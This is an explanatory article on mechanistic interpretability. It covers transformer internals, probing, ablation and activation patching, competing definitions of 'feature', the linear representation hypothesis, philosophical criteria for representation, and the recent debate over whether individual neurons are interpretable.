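# Conceptual frameworks in mechanistic interpretability and how to judge their validity

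## What a description of a network's internals consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains what a neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and the training data. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs, so nobody decides what any single weight is for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary file, which a machine can run but a person cannot easily read.

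Researchers use several competing vocabularies to explain a network's internals. Some describe individual neurons, while others describe directions, circuits, curved shapes or a "workspace", a term from psychology. A framework is one of these vocabularies together with the claim that its units describe the network correctly, or at least usefully. To judge that claim, one has to know what numbers the network contains.

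### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the numbers passing through the layers change with each input. An activation is the value that one unit takes on one input, and a layer's activations together form a vector. This vector is a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. With two units, the space is a plane. Layers in real models have hundreds or thousands of units, too many to picture, but the geometry is the same.

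Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A competent model continues it with "Rome". For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the standard design a layer adds to it twice:

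h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the stream as it enters the layer, Attn for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its multilayer perceptron. At any depth, the stream equals the starting vectors plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far (leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of splitting a transformer into additive parts. The sum is exact, but the whole network is not additive, because what layer 20 adds depends nonlinearly on what layer 5 added.

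Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, it scores the query against the keys of that token and the earlier ones, then converts the scores into proportions that sum to one. It adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds the product to the stream at that token's position. In the example, a head that gives "Colosseum" a high score at the position of "in" can carry information about the landmark to that position, where the model predicts the next word.

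The MLP applies the formula W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to each token separately. The function σ acts on one number at a time; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of σ are the neurons' activations. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which determines what it responds to, and a column of W₂, which determines what it adds to the stream when it is active.

### One vector, several descriptions

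Suppose a layer has only two units. Its activation vector at the last token is (4, 2) for "The Colosseum is in" and (2, 4) for "The Louvre is in". One description of these vectors uses the coordinate axes, and another uses the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that (4, 2) = 3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1).

| Prompt | First axis | Second axis | Amount of (1, 1) | Amount of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
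| The Louvre is in | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Both descriptions rebuild the vectors exactly. The second is neater, which is weak evidence in its favor. In it, the prompts agree along (1, 1) and differ in sign along (1, −1), so one might label these directions "landmark" and "Rome, not Paris". Other descriptions are also possible. With a list of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), there are infinitely many ways to build (4, 2). Even if only positive amounts of at most two directions are allowed, there are two ways: 4 of the first and 2 of the second, or 2 of the first and 2 of the third. Lists longer than the number of dimensions are normal in current work, because many researchers believe that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition). A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in Rome. *Understanding AI from the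 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for the internal structure that carries the property.

Sometimes the architecture favours one set of axes. In the hidden layer of an MLP, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but it would change the same point differently if the axes were rotated first. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, call such axes a privileged basis, and note that features can line up with them but need not. The residual stream has no comparable operation. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate every vector in it, rotate the surrounding weight matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs. The architecture therefore gives no coordinate of the stream special status, but in practice some coordinates do stand out. The Anthropic note *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes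 this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. If so, the special coordinates would be a by-product of training, with no necessary link to what they represent.

### Reading, removing and copying activations

Researchers do three basic things with activations. The first is to read them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on saved activations, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. For the Colosseum prompt, a researcher would run the model on a few hundred prompts about landmarks in Rome and Paris, save the activation vector h at one layer and one token, and fit a direction w so that w·h is high for Rome and low for Paris. The researcher would then test the probe on landmarks left out of the fitting. In the two-unit example, w = (1, −1) works, giving scores of 2 for Rome and −2 for Paris.

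Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. For example, a researcher can run "The Colosseum is in" with the output of one MLP set to zero and measure how far the probability of "Rome" falls. The information lost depends on which unit is removed. Removing the direction (1, −1) from the two example vectors turns both into (3, 3), so later layers cannot distinguish the landmarks. Zeroing the first axis instead gives (0, 2) and (0, 4), which later layers could still distinguish.

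The replacement value matters too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zeros typically put a network into states that did not occur in training, so a drop in performance may reflect the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the component. Using an average value disrupts the network less. Resampling substitutes values from other inputs, one at a time, and averages the effects.

Even a well-made ablation is a blunt instrument. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the activations on this prompt also carry the information that the sentence is English and that it states a fact about a place. "Rome" may become less likely because the ablation damaged any of these. Activation patching narrows the question by copying an activation from one run into another:

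1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for other components.

The two prompts share their language and form, so a shift points to components that handle the landmark. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out components that handle the language. A patching result is therefore always about the difference between two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the result also depends on technical choices, and recommends a second prompt of the same kind as the first so that the model processes familiar kinds of input.

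The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original run shows which components the behaviour needs, while copying from the original into the altered run shows which are enough to restore it. Restoring one component has no effect if the answer also requires another, and breaking one has no effect if another can produce the answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases of this redundancy, in which backup heads become active when an ablation disables the usual head, and cite an estimate that the backups restore about 70% of the lost effect.

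### Why a successful probe does not prove use

A probe on the vector at "Colosseum" after the last layer may well separate Roman landmarks from Parisian ones. But the model predicts the word after "in" from the vector at "in", and no attention head remains to move information between the two positions. The model therefore doesn't use the information in that final "Colosseum" vector for this prediction, and patching the vector cannot change the answer, however accurate the probe is.

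Experiments find the same gap even where the architecture does not guarantee it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count shapes. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing the shapes recovered the total with over 90% accuracy, but patching in the corresponding vectors from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same image patches did poorly, yet patching changed the answer. A weak probe therefore does not prove that the information is absent. Patching in the middle layers moved the count towards that of the other image without reliably reaching it, which suggests that the vectors carried part of the information needed for the count.

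One reason for the gap is that networks keep information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, almost exactly as well as from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. In one model, accuracy fell from 82% to 61% when the word vectors started out random, while guessing would give 50%.

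To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers can erase that information and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Probes had identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet word prediction accuracy was still 94% after that information was erased. Probes for coarse parts of speech reached 92%, and erasing that information lowered word prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 points for removing the same number of random directions. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The experiment tests only whether the network uses the information after the point of erasure, so an earlier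 layer could already have used the phrase boundaries.

Newer models show the same pattern to varying degrees. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover the relation between a concept and its parent category in four models. The directions influenced word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models but only weakly in Qwen3 14B. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials that the model got wrong.

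*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B into entries of a learned dictionary. Removing entries that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of true/false answers. Removing entries that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random entries flipped 1%. On statements not used to select the entries, and with a smaller set of entries, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the difference.

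Erasure can also fail to reveal that a network uses a piece of information. Barez and colleagues caution that the output may stay the same because the network holds a second copy of the information or reaches the answer by another route. They recommend using probes to detect information and suggest hypotheses, and interventions to test whether the network uses that information.

### The four parts of a framework

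Probes and patches produce measurements at particular locations in a network. A framework adds four things: units, a rule for finding them, a meaning for each, and a claim about how they combine. If the units are neurons, finding them is trivial because the architecture defines them. Each neuron's meaning is usually inferred from the inputs that activate it most, and neurons combine by adding their outputs to the residual stream. If the units are entries in a learned dictionary, they are found by training the dictionary on a large sample of activations to reconstruct each vector from a few entries. The framework then claims that the network's activations are closely approximated by weighted sums of these entries.

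Each part can be wrong while the others are right. In the two-unit example, (1, −1) might be the right unit but have a meaning other than "Rome, not Paris". The Colosseum and the Louvre also differ in country, age and type of building, and two prompts cannot show which difference (1, −1) represents. The meaning could also be right but the combination wrong, if the next layer responds to (1, −1) only when (1, 1) is also large.

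New vocabularies generally arose as earlier ones ran into trouble. From about 2014 researchers inspected single units in vision models and found detectors for edges and more complex patterns, though the idea that a network spreads a concept over many units goes back to the 1980s. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and from about 2022 researchers turned to directions in activation space and to dictionaries that a second network learns from activations. By mid-2024 they had trained such dictionaries on models with billions of weights. In 2025 and 2026 several competing vocabularies gained support, including curved shapes in activation space, pieces of the weights themselves, and accounts in plain language or psychological terms. The older vocabularies remain in use.

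### Why there is no answer key

Someone who reverse engineers a compiled program can sometimes check the result against the source code, but a trained network never had source code, and no author chose its variables. Its weights and activations can be inspected in full, but they do not show which units are the right ones. As the two-unit example showed, even a perfect reconstruction is not enough to settle on one description.

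Judging validity therefore requires several tests with different weaknesses. Barez and colleagues propose five, and hold that none is enough alone. The first is whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions. The second is how much of the behaviour the description covers, and the third is whether the description still holds when the random seed changes or the prompt is rephrased. The fourth is whether the parts it names are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. The fifth is whether people who have read the description predict the model's behaviour better than people who have not. An explanation can do well on the last test by being persuasive, so that test should be combined with interventions. Interventions can show that a component matters without showing what it represents.

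Researchers can test an interpretability method by building a small network that implements an algorithm they already know and checking whether the method recovers it. A method that fails this test has a serious problem. Success justifies some trust, but how much of it carries over to a large language model depends on how closely that model's internals resemble the small network's, which is unknown.

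## How to state what a framework claims

A test can count against a claim only if the claim rules something out. Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things, so what "the model has a negation feature" rules out depends on which meaning is intended. A result can refute the sentence under one meaning but not under another.

### What researchers mean by "feature"

Some definitions place features in the input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. It distinguishes this pattern from the feature vector, which gives the direction and strength of the encoding, and from the feature activation, which measures how strongly the pattern is present in one input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) adds that humans must be able to interpret the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition*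 (2022) suggested defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. That is hard to check because such a network may not exist.

Other definitions place features inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines them as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace (a line, a plane or something larger) and treats whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Work with sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for learning a dictionary, often uses the word for a dictionary entry, also called a latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it this way, and its title shows the difficulty, because a "coffee feature" that responds to coffins is still a good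 dictionary entry even though it detects coffee poorly.

Barez and colleagues combine the two sides by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a human name. This definition of a feature is demanding because researchers cannot call a direction a feature until an intervention has succeeded.

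| Sense of "feature" | "The model has a negation feature" means | It is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | Some layer encodes whether a sentence is negated | No layer's activations distinguish negated sentences from others |
| Human-readable concept | Some layer encodes a property that people would recognise as negation | The activations follow a pattern that no reader would call negation |
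| Direction | One line in activation space carries the property | The information is present only in a form that no single line captures |
| Dictionary entry | A particular dictionary has an entry that is active on negated sentences | No entry fits, though the fault may lie in the dictionary |
| Structure with a causal role | A structure predicts negation and affects how the model handles it | Changing the structure leaves the handling of negation as it was |

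### Vehicle and content

The standard way to avoid this confusion in philosophy of mind is to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this distinction to interpretability researchers. A vehicle is an internal component whose function is to encode information, and its content is the external condition that the information concerns. In the Colosseum example, the direction (1, −1) was the vehicle and "Rome, not Paris" was the proposed content.

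Content and vehicles raise different research questions. A question about content is whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text, while a question about vehicles is whether it does so with single neurons or other directions. Williams and colleagues also take up the philosopher David Chalmers's point that talking generally of "features" obscures the difference between representing a property and representing a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. How a network might build representations of facts from representations of properties is an open question.

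Philosophers also disagree about what gives a vehicle its content. A vehicle that is active on pictures of cats might represent cats or merely cat-shaped things. Proposed answers appeal to the inputs that activate a vehicle, the behaviour it leads to, its relations to other vehicles, and a match in structure between internal activity and the outside domain. The question matters in practice because a direction with a high value on "The door is not open" might carry the content "this sentence is negated", "this sentence contains the word 'not'" or "the door is closed". To decide between these, we need sentences on which the direction's value would differ depending on which content it carries.

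The size of an activation also needs interpreting. For a graded property such as furriness, a larger value may mean more of the property. Negation has no degrees, so a doubled value doesn't mean that a sentence is twice as negated. For such properties, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the value as how strongly the model represents the input as involving the property.

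### The weak and strong hypotheses

The most influential framework of recent years rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak form of the claim covers only some features, while the strong form covers all or nearly all of them. The weak form has good support, because researchers have found many directions that they can both read and manipulate, including one that affects whether a model refuses a request. More such examples add little support for the strong form, because they do not rule out that networks also represent features in other ways.

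The strong form often comes with a second assumption, that each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand in isolation. Neither assumption implies the other. A network could compute entirely with directions, but some of them could work like the counter in a program's loop, which has an exact function but matches no property of the input or output. Nobody could discover the meaning of such a direction by reading the texts that activate it. A network could also represent only properties that people can understand, but in a nonlinear format. Together, but not separately, the assumptions imply that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole network. Proposals to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one depend on both assumptions.

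Daniel Dennett gives a philosophical reason to doubt that such a catalogue could be complete. In *Styles of Mental Representation*, he argues that a system can know something without containing an item that stands for it. Knowledge is explicit when there is such an item, like a figure in a spreadsheet cell. It is tacit when the system reliably behaves in the right way although no part of it stands for what it knows. A chess player may well have an explicit inner picture of the board, but something must then choose a move on that board. The explanation cannot appeal to further inner boards forever, so at some point there must be machinery that moves knights correctly without containing anything that stands for how they move.

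The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers one move because a deep search found better positions on average after that move. The program stores its choice explicitly, but the reason may exist only in the search as a whole. So tacit knowledge is possible, and a list of directions could omit what matters most. We can't infer from this example how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, since language models have no such search built in.

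Even a genuine direction may not answer the main question, which is how the model detects the feature. An "Arabic" direction shows where a model stores the result of recognising Arabic, but it would look the same whether the model checked for letters of the Arabic alphabet or did a much more complicated analysis of grammar.

Refuting the strong hypothesis would require a mechanism with a clear function that can't be described well in terms of single directions. Features that need two or more dimensions are candidates. Every MLP also seems to be a candidate, because MLPs are nonlinear. Defenders can reply that the hypothesis is about the format of the information, not the steps that transform it, and that MLPs may approximately take directions as input and produce directions as output. This reply is fair, but if the steps between directions can be arbitrarily nonlinear, the hypothesis explains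 much less of the computation.

A harder objection is that the strong hypothesis might be true of directions that no human can understand, in which case failing to find intelligible directions would be no evidence against it. The best answer is to define the unit by what it does in the network and treat intelligibility separately. Failed attempts to steer a model along a direction are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the researcher may have picked the wrong direction.

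Vagueness protects the hypothesis from all of this. If "feature" has no fixed meaning, researchers can call a circular arrangement of activations a two-dimensional feature, and call anything unexplained a feature that a larger dictionary will find. Each amendment may be reasonable, but it creates a new claim, which evidence for the old one does not automatically support.

The appeal to larger dictionaries especially needs a limit. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A dictionary with enough entries can give each of the nine coloured shapes its own entry, and in the extreme case it can store every data point, reconstructing the activations perfectly without explaining how the network represents anything. A testable version of the strong hypothesis therefore has to predict more than accurate reconstruction, for instance that the set of entries stabilises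 as dictionaries grow.

### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

The strong hypothesis is a claim about format. Researchers also make claims about why a model behaves as it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four conditions that such an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic.

The claim must be model-level, meaning it is about the network itself and not the software around it. "The assistant gave the right date because it searched the web" fails this condition, even if it is true.

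An explanation must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation describes a causal chain, but the aether doesn't exist.

An explanation must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" fails because it mentions something real but gives no steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law instead of giving the steps, which are that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod. Correlations also fail (shark attacks predict ice cream sales), as do statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood" or "this direction is there to handle negation."

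Finally, the claim must be falsifiable. "The model represents negation somewhere, in some form" is not, because however many searches fail, one can always propose another place or form.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend these conditions to mark the boundary of a field, and they accept that explanations outside it can be useful. They also ask that the intermediate values in an explanation match the model's activations layer by layer, which they call explanatory faithfulness. Matching outputs is not enough, because an explanation that reproduces a model's answers may still describe the wrong procedure, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps.

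### Real units or useful summaries

The ontic condition assumes realism, the view that the units in a good description exist in the network whether or not anyone finds them useful. An instrumentalist treats these units as summaries that help people predict or control the model. For example, people can predict a calculator's answers by assuming that it represents numbers and applies the rules of arithmetic, whatever its electronics do.

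Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. For example, theories about electrons predict new results so well that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing like an electron existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to networks, which predict unseen data so well that their internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass causal tests of representation, the explanation is probably close to what the network does. They conclude that there is a single underlying explanation to find.

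Uniqueness is the weakest part of the argument. The two-unit example had several exact descriptions. Joshi and colleagues point out that one can also apply any invertible transformation to an autoencoder's internal coordinates and undo it in the decoder. Predictive success therefore supports every description that predicts equally well.

Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition on other grounds. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. If there is no single correct list of dictionary entries, it is not an anomaly when a larger dictionary splits one entry into several finer ones, though researchers often treat it as one. This pluralism is compatible with a modest realism, since several descriptions can each identify real causes at a different level of detail.

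The two readings need different evidence. A realist has to show that the units predict intermediate activations, that interventions on them have the predicted effects, and that rival descriptions do worse. An instrumentalist has to name a purpose and show that the description serves it on new cases better than a simpler method.

An instrumentalist has less to show, but still has to say where the framework stops being useful. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it depends on structure that matters there too, and they cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two descriptions that are equally useful today may not be equally useful under an intervention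 that nobody has tried.

### When an internal state represents something

Machine learning papers often call any activation vector a "representation". Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses the stricter sense found in the philosophy of cognitive science and proposes three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can in principle be wrong about the property.

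Probes test the first criterion. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the sentences in a test are negated, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences then indicates that the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits about negation.

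The probing experiments showed that a network can carry information it does not use. To test whether the network uses the information, Harding asks whether performance falls when an intervention reduces that information and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the intervention should make it less available to every successful probe that might plausibly read it as those layers do.

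Leaving everything else unchanged is as hard here as in the Colosseum ablation. Harding gives the example of BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us". BERT ranks "waves" above "wave", perhaps because it represents which nouns are singular. Trying to erase that information might also damage the information about which noun is the subject. Williams and colleagues report Harding's related criticism that repeatedly removing probe directions, as *Amnesic Probing* does, cannot distinguish the intended property from others that vary with it.

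The third criterion matters for explaining mistakes. Harding imagines BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone explaining that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the criterion into a patching test, which copies activations that carry a property into a run on an input that lacks it and checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the input as having it.

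*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because doing so makes claims about what a model represents less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the third criterion redundant for its own purposes and adds requirements specific to beliefs, including coherence. The patching test is worth running whoever is right, because a successful patch produces a particular error that the researcher predicted.

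### Writing out one claim

The wording of a claim should match the kind of evidence behind it. Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence of association, evidence from interventions, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes refusal, they can say that the intervention has this effect under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

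A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers rated about half as open to a stronger reading than the evidence allowed. The ratings depended on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", whose strength varies by convention, so the figure measures loose wording rather than false results.

"This direction represents negation" is open to the same misreading. A testable version might look like this, with an invented model and thresholds:

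| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One direction v in the residual stream after layer 12 of a named model, read at the last token of a sentence |
| Content | The sentence's main clause is negated |
| Scope | Short English statements, when the model answers yes-or-no questions about them |
| Completeness | Partial: removing v should cost the model at least half of its advantage over guessing on negated statements |
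| Uniqueness | None claimed: other directions may work as well |
| Intended use | Detecting when the model has missed a negation |
| What would refute it | Failure on the tests of content, use, error or detection below |

The content test requires sentences that separate negation from features that usually accompany it, such as the word "not". The value along v should be high for "The door is not open" and for "Nobody opened the door", which lacks the word "not". It should be low for "The door is closed", which describes the same situation as the first sentence without a negation, and for "Not only the door but also the window is open", which contains "not" but has no negated claim.

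For the test of use, removing v should make the model answer as if the door were open, while removing random directions should have little effect. For the test of error, adding v to "The door is open" should make the model answer "no" when asked whether the door is open, without changing its answer about what the sentence describes. The intended use needs a separate check that the activation along v is lower on negated statements the model misreads than on those it reads correctly.

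A failed test shows which entry to change. If v is high on the "not only" sentence, the vehicle may be sound, but its content is closer to "contains the word 'not'". If the tests succeed on statements about doors and fail on statements about people, the scope is too wide. If a probe along v stays accurate but removing or adding v changes nothing, the evidence supports only the claim that negation can be decoded from layer 12.

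## Neurons as units

Neurons are the obvious first choice of unit. The architecture defines them, so researchers don't have to train a second network to find them, and together they account for everything an MLP does. The MLP also applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which can encourage features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

For several years, most researchers believed that training usually didn't make individual neurons usable as units of analysis. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported that neurons are much more usable than researchers had thought.

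### What a gated neuron computes

In the MLP formula given earlier, each neuron had one row of input weights. Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen models discussed below, have gated neurons instead, in a design called SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, g (the gate) and u (called "up"). If h is the residual stream at one token, after normalisation, the neuron's activation is

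a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

and the neuron adds a·w to the stream, where w is its column of output weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron has much effect, and u·h determines the sign and much of the size. With g·h = 3 and u·h = −2, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron strongly subtracts w. With g·h = −3 and the same u·h, it is only about 0.3.

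A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron has two poles, one that adds w to the residual stream and one that subtracts it. The two poles can respond to different inputs, but w is the same on every input, so the neuron can only move the stream along one line.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made an early and detailed case for studying neurons, using the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Its best example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Images optimised to activate these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. As the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's activation fell while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The weights from earlier layers showed how the neurons detect curves, later neurons used the result to detect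 circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. Few neurons have been examined as thoroughly since, and these tests are still a good guide to the evidence needed to label a neuron, because they cover its inputs, its weights and its use by later layers.

The most famous counterexample, from the same essay, is neuron 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. They denied that this neuron was detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images optimised to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

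Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector in one layer, and its output seemed to spread over neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They proposed that the network was saving neurons by storing the car feature in neurons for other features that rarely occur alongside it, which they called superposition.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. A human rater scored that model's neurons on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used one language model to explain another's neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls both figures,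 the second from a project he started. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clean examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models, but most of the field turned to learned dictionaries. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still described widespread polysemanticity as the fundamental obstacle to interpreting neurons.

The 2023 scores depended on the explainers as well as the neurons. A low score can mean either that a neuron has no simple description or that the person or program looking for one failed to find it.

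### The argument that networks are already clean

Cammarata, who helped find the original car circuit, argued in October 2026 that he and his co-authors had misread it, and that neurons are the legible building blocks of neural networks after all. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable. Replications by outsiders therefore matter more than usual.

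Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features to share neurons, a better architecture of the same size should not have helped so much.

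Cammarata now says that no later neuron in the car circuit uses the combination of dog neurons in which the network had supposedly stored the car. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

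The claim that the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars contradicts what he and his co-authors wrote in 2020. More pictures of cats and cars cannot show which account is right. Researchers would need to test the neuron on drawings of bare V shapes, and on cats and cars that lack the shape. If the neuron doesn't respond to the bare V's, the shared shape is only an after-the-fact explanation.

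Cammarata's more general explanation is a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing during training and then comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The danger is that a chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two things. Researchers can test the hypothesis by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the steps appear in the predicted order. If a neuron responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", that would count against this explanation of that neuron.

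The phrase "already clean" combines the claims that people can label neurons accurately, that a model needs only a few of its neurons on each token, and that it does not use superposition. Any one of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### Can people label neurons?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles do one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. He estimates that roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

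Counting poles instead of neurons makes the 90% easier to reach than it sounds. A neuron that responds to legal text at its positive pole and to recipes at its negative pole counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81% of neurons would be clean at both, and some of those would still respond to unrelated things at each pole.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on other choices, such as how weak an activation to consider and which tool to use. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor may or may not count these as the same job. An automated audit assigned unrelated jobs to this neuron when it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Cammarata asks readers to treat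 the number as a rough guide.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on the observer's concepts. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* describes an imaginary culture with one word for gates that people walk through and another for gates that vehicles drive through. To someone from that culture, the English word "gate" might look polysemantic. Similarly, a neuron with a single meaning could look polysemantic to English speakers if English has no name for that meaning. So a percentage of neurons with "one job" means little until the auditors publish their rule for merging and splitting jobs and other people who apply the rule reach similar counts.

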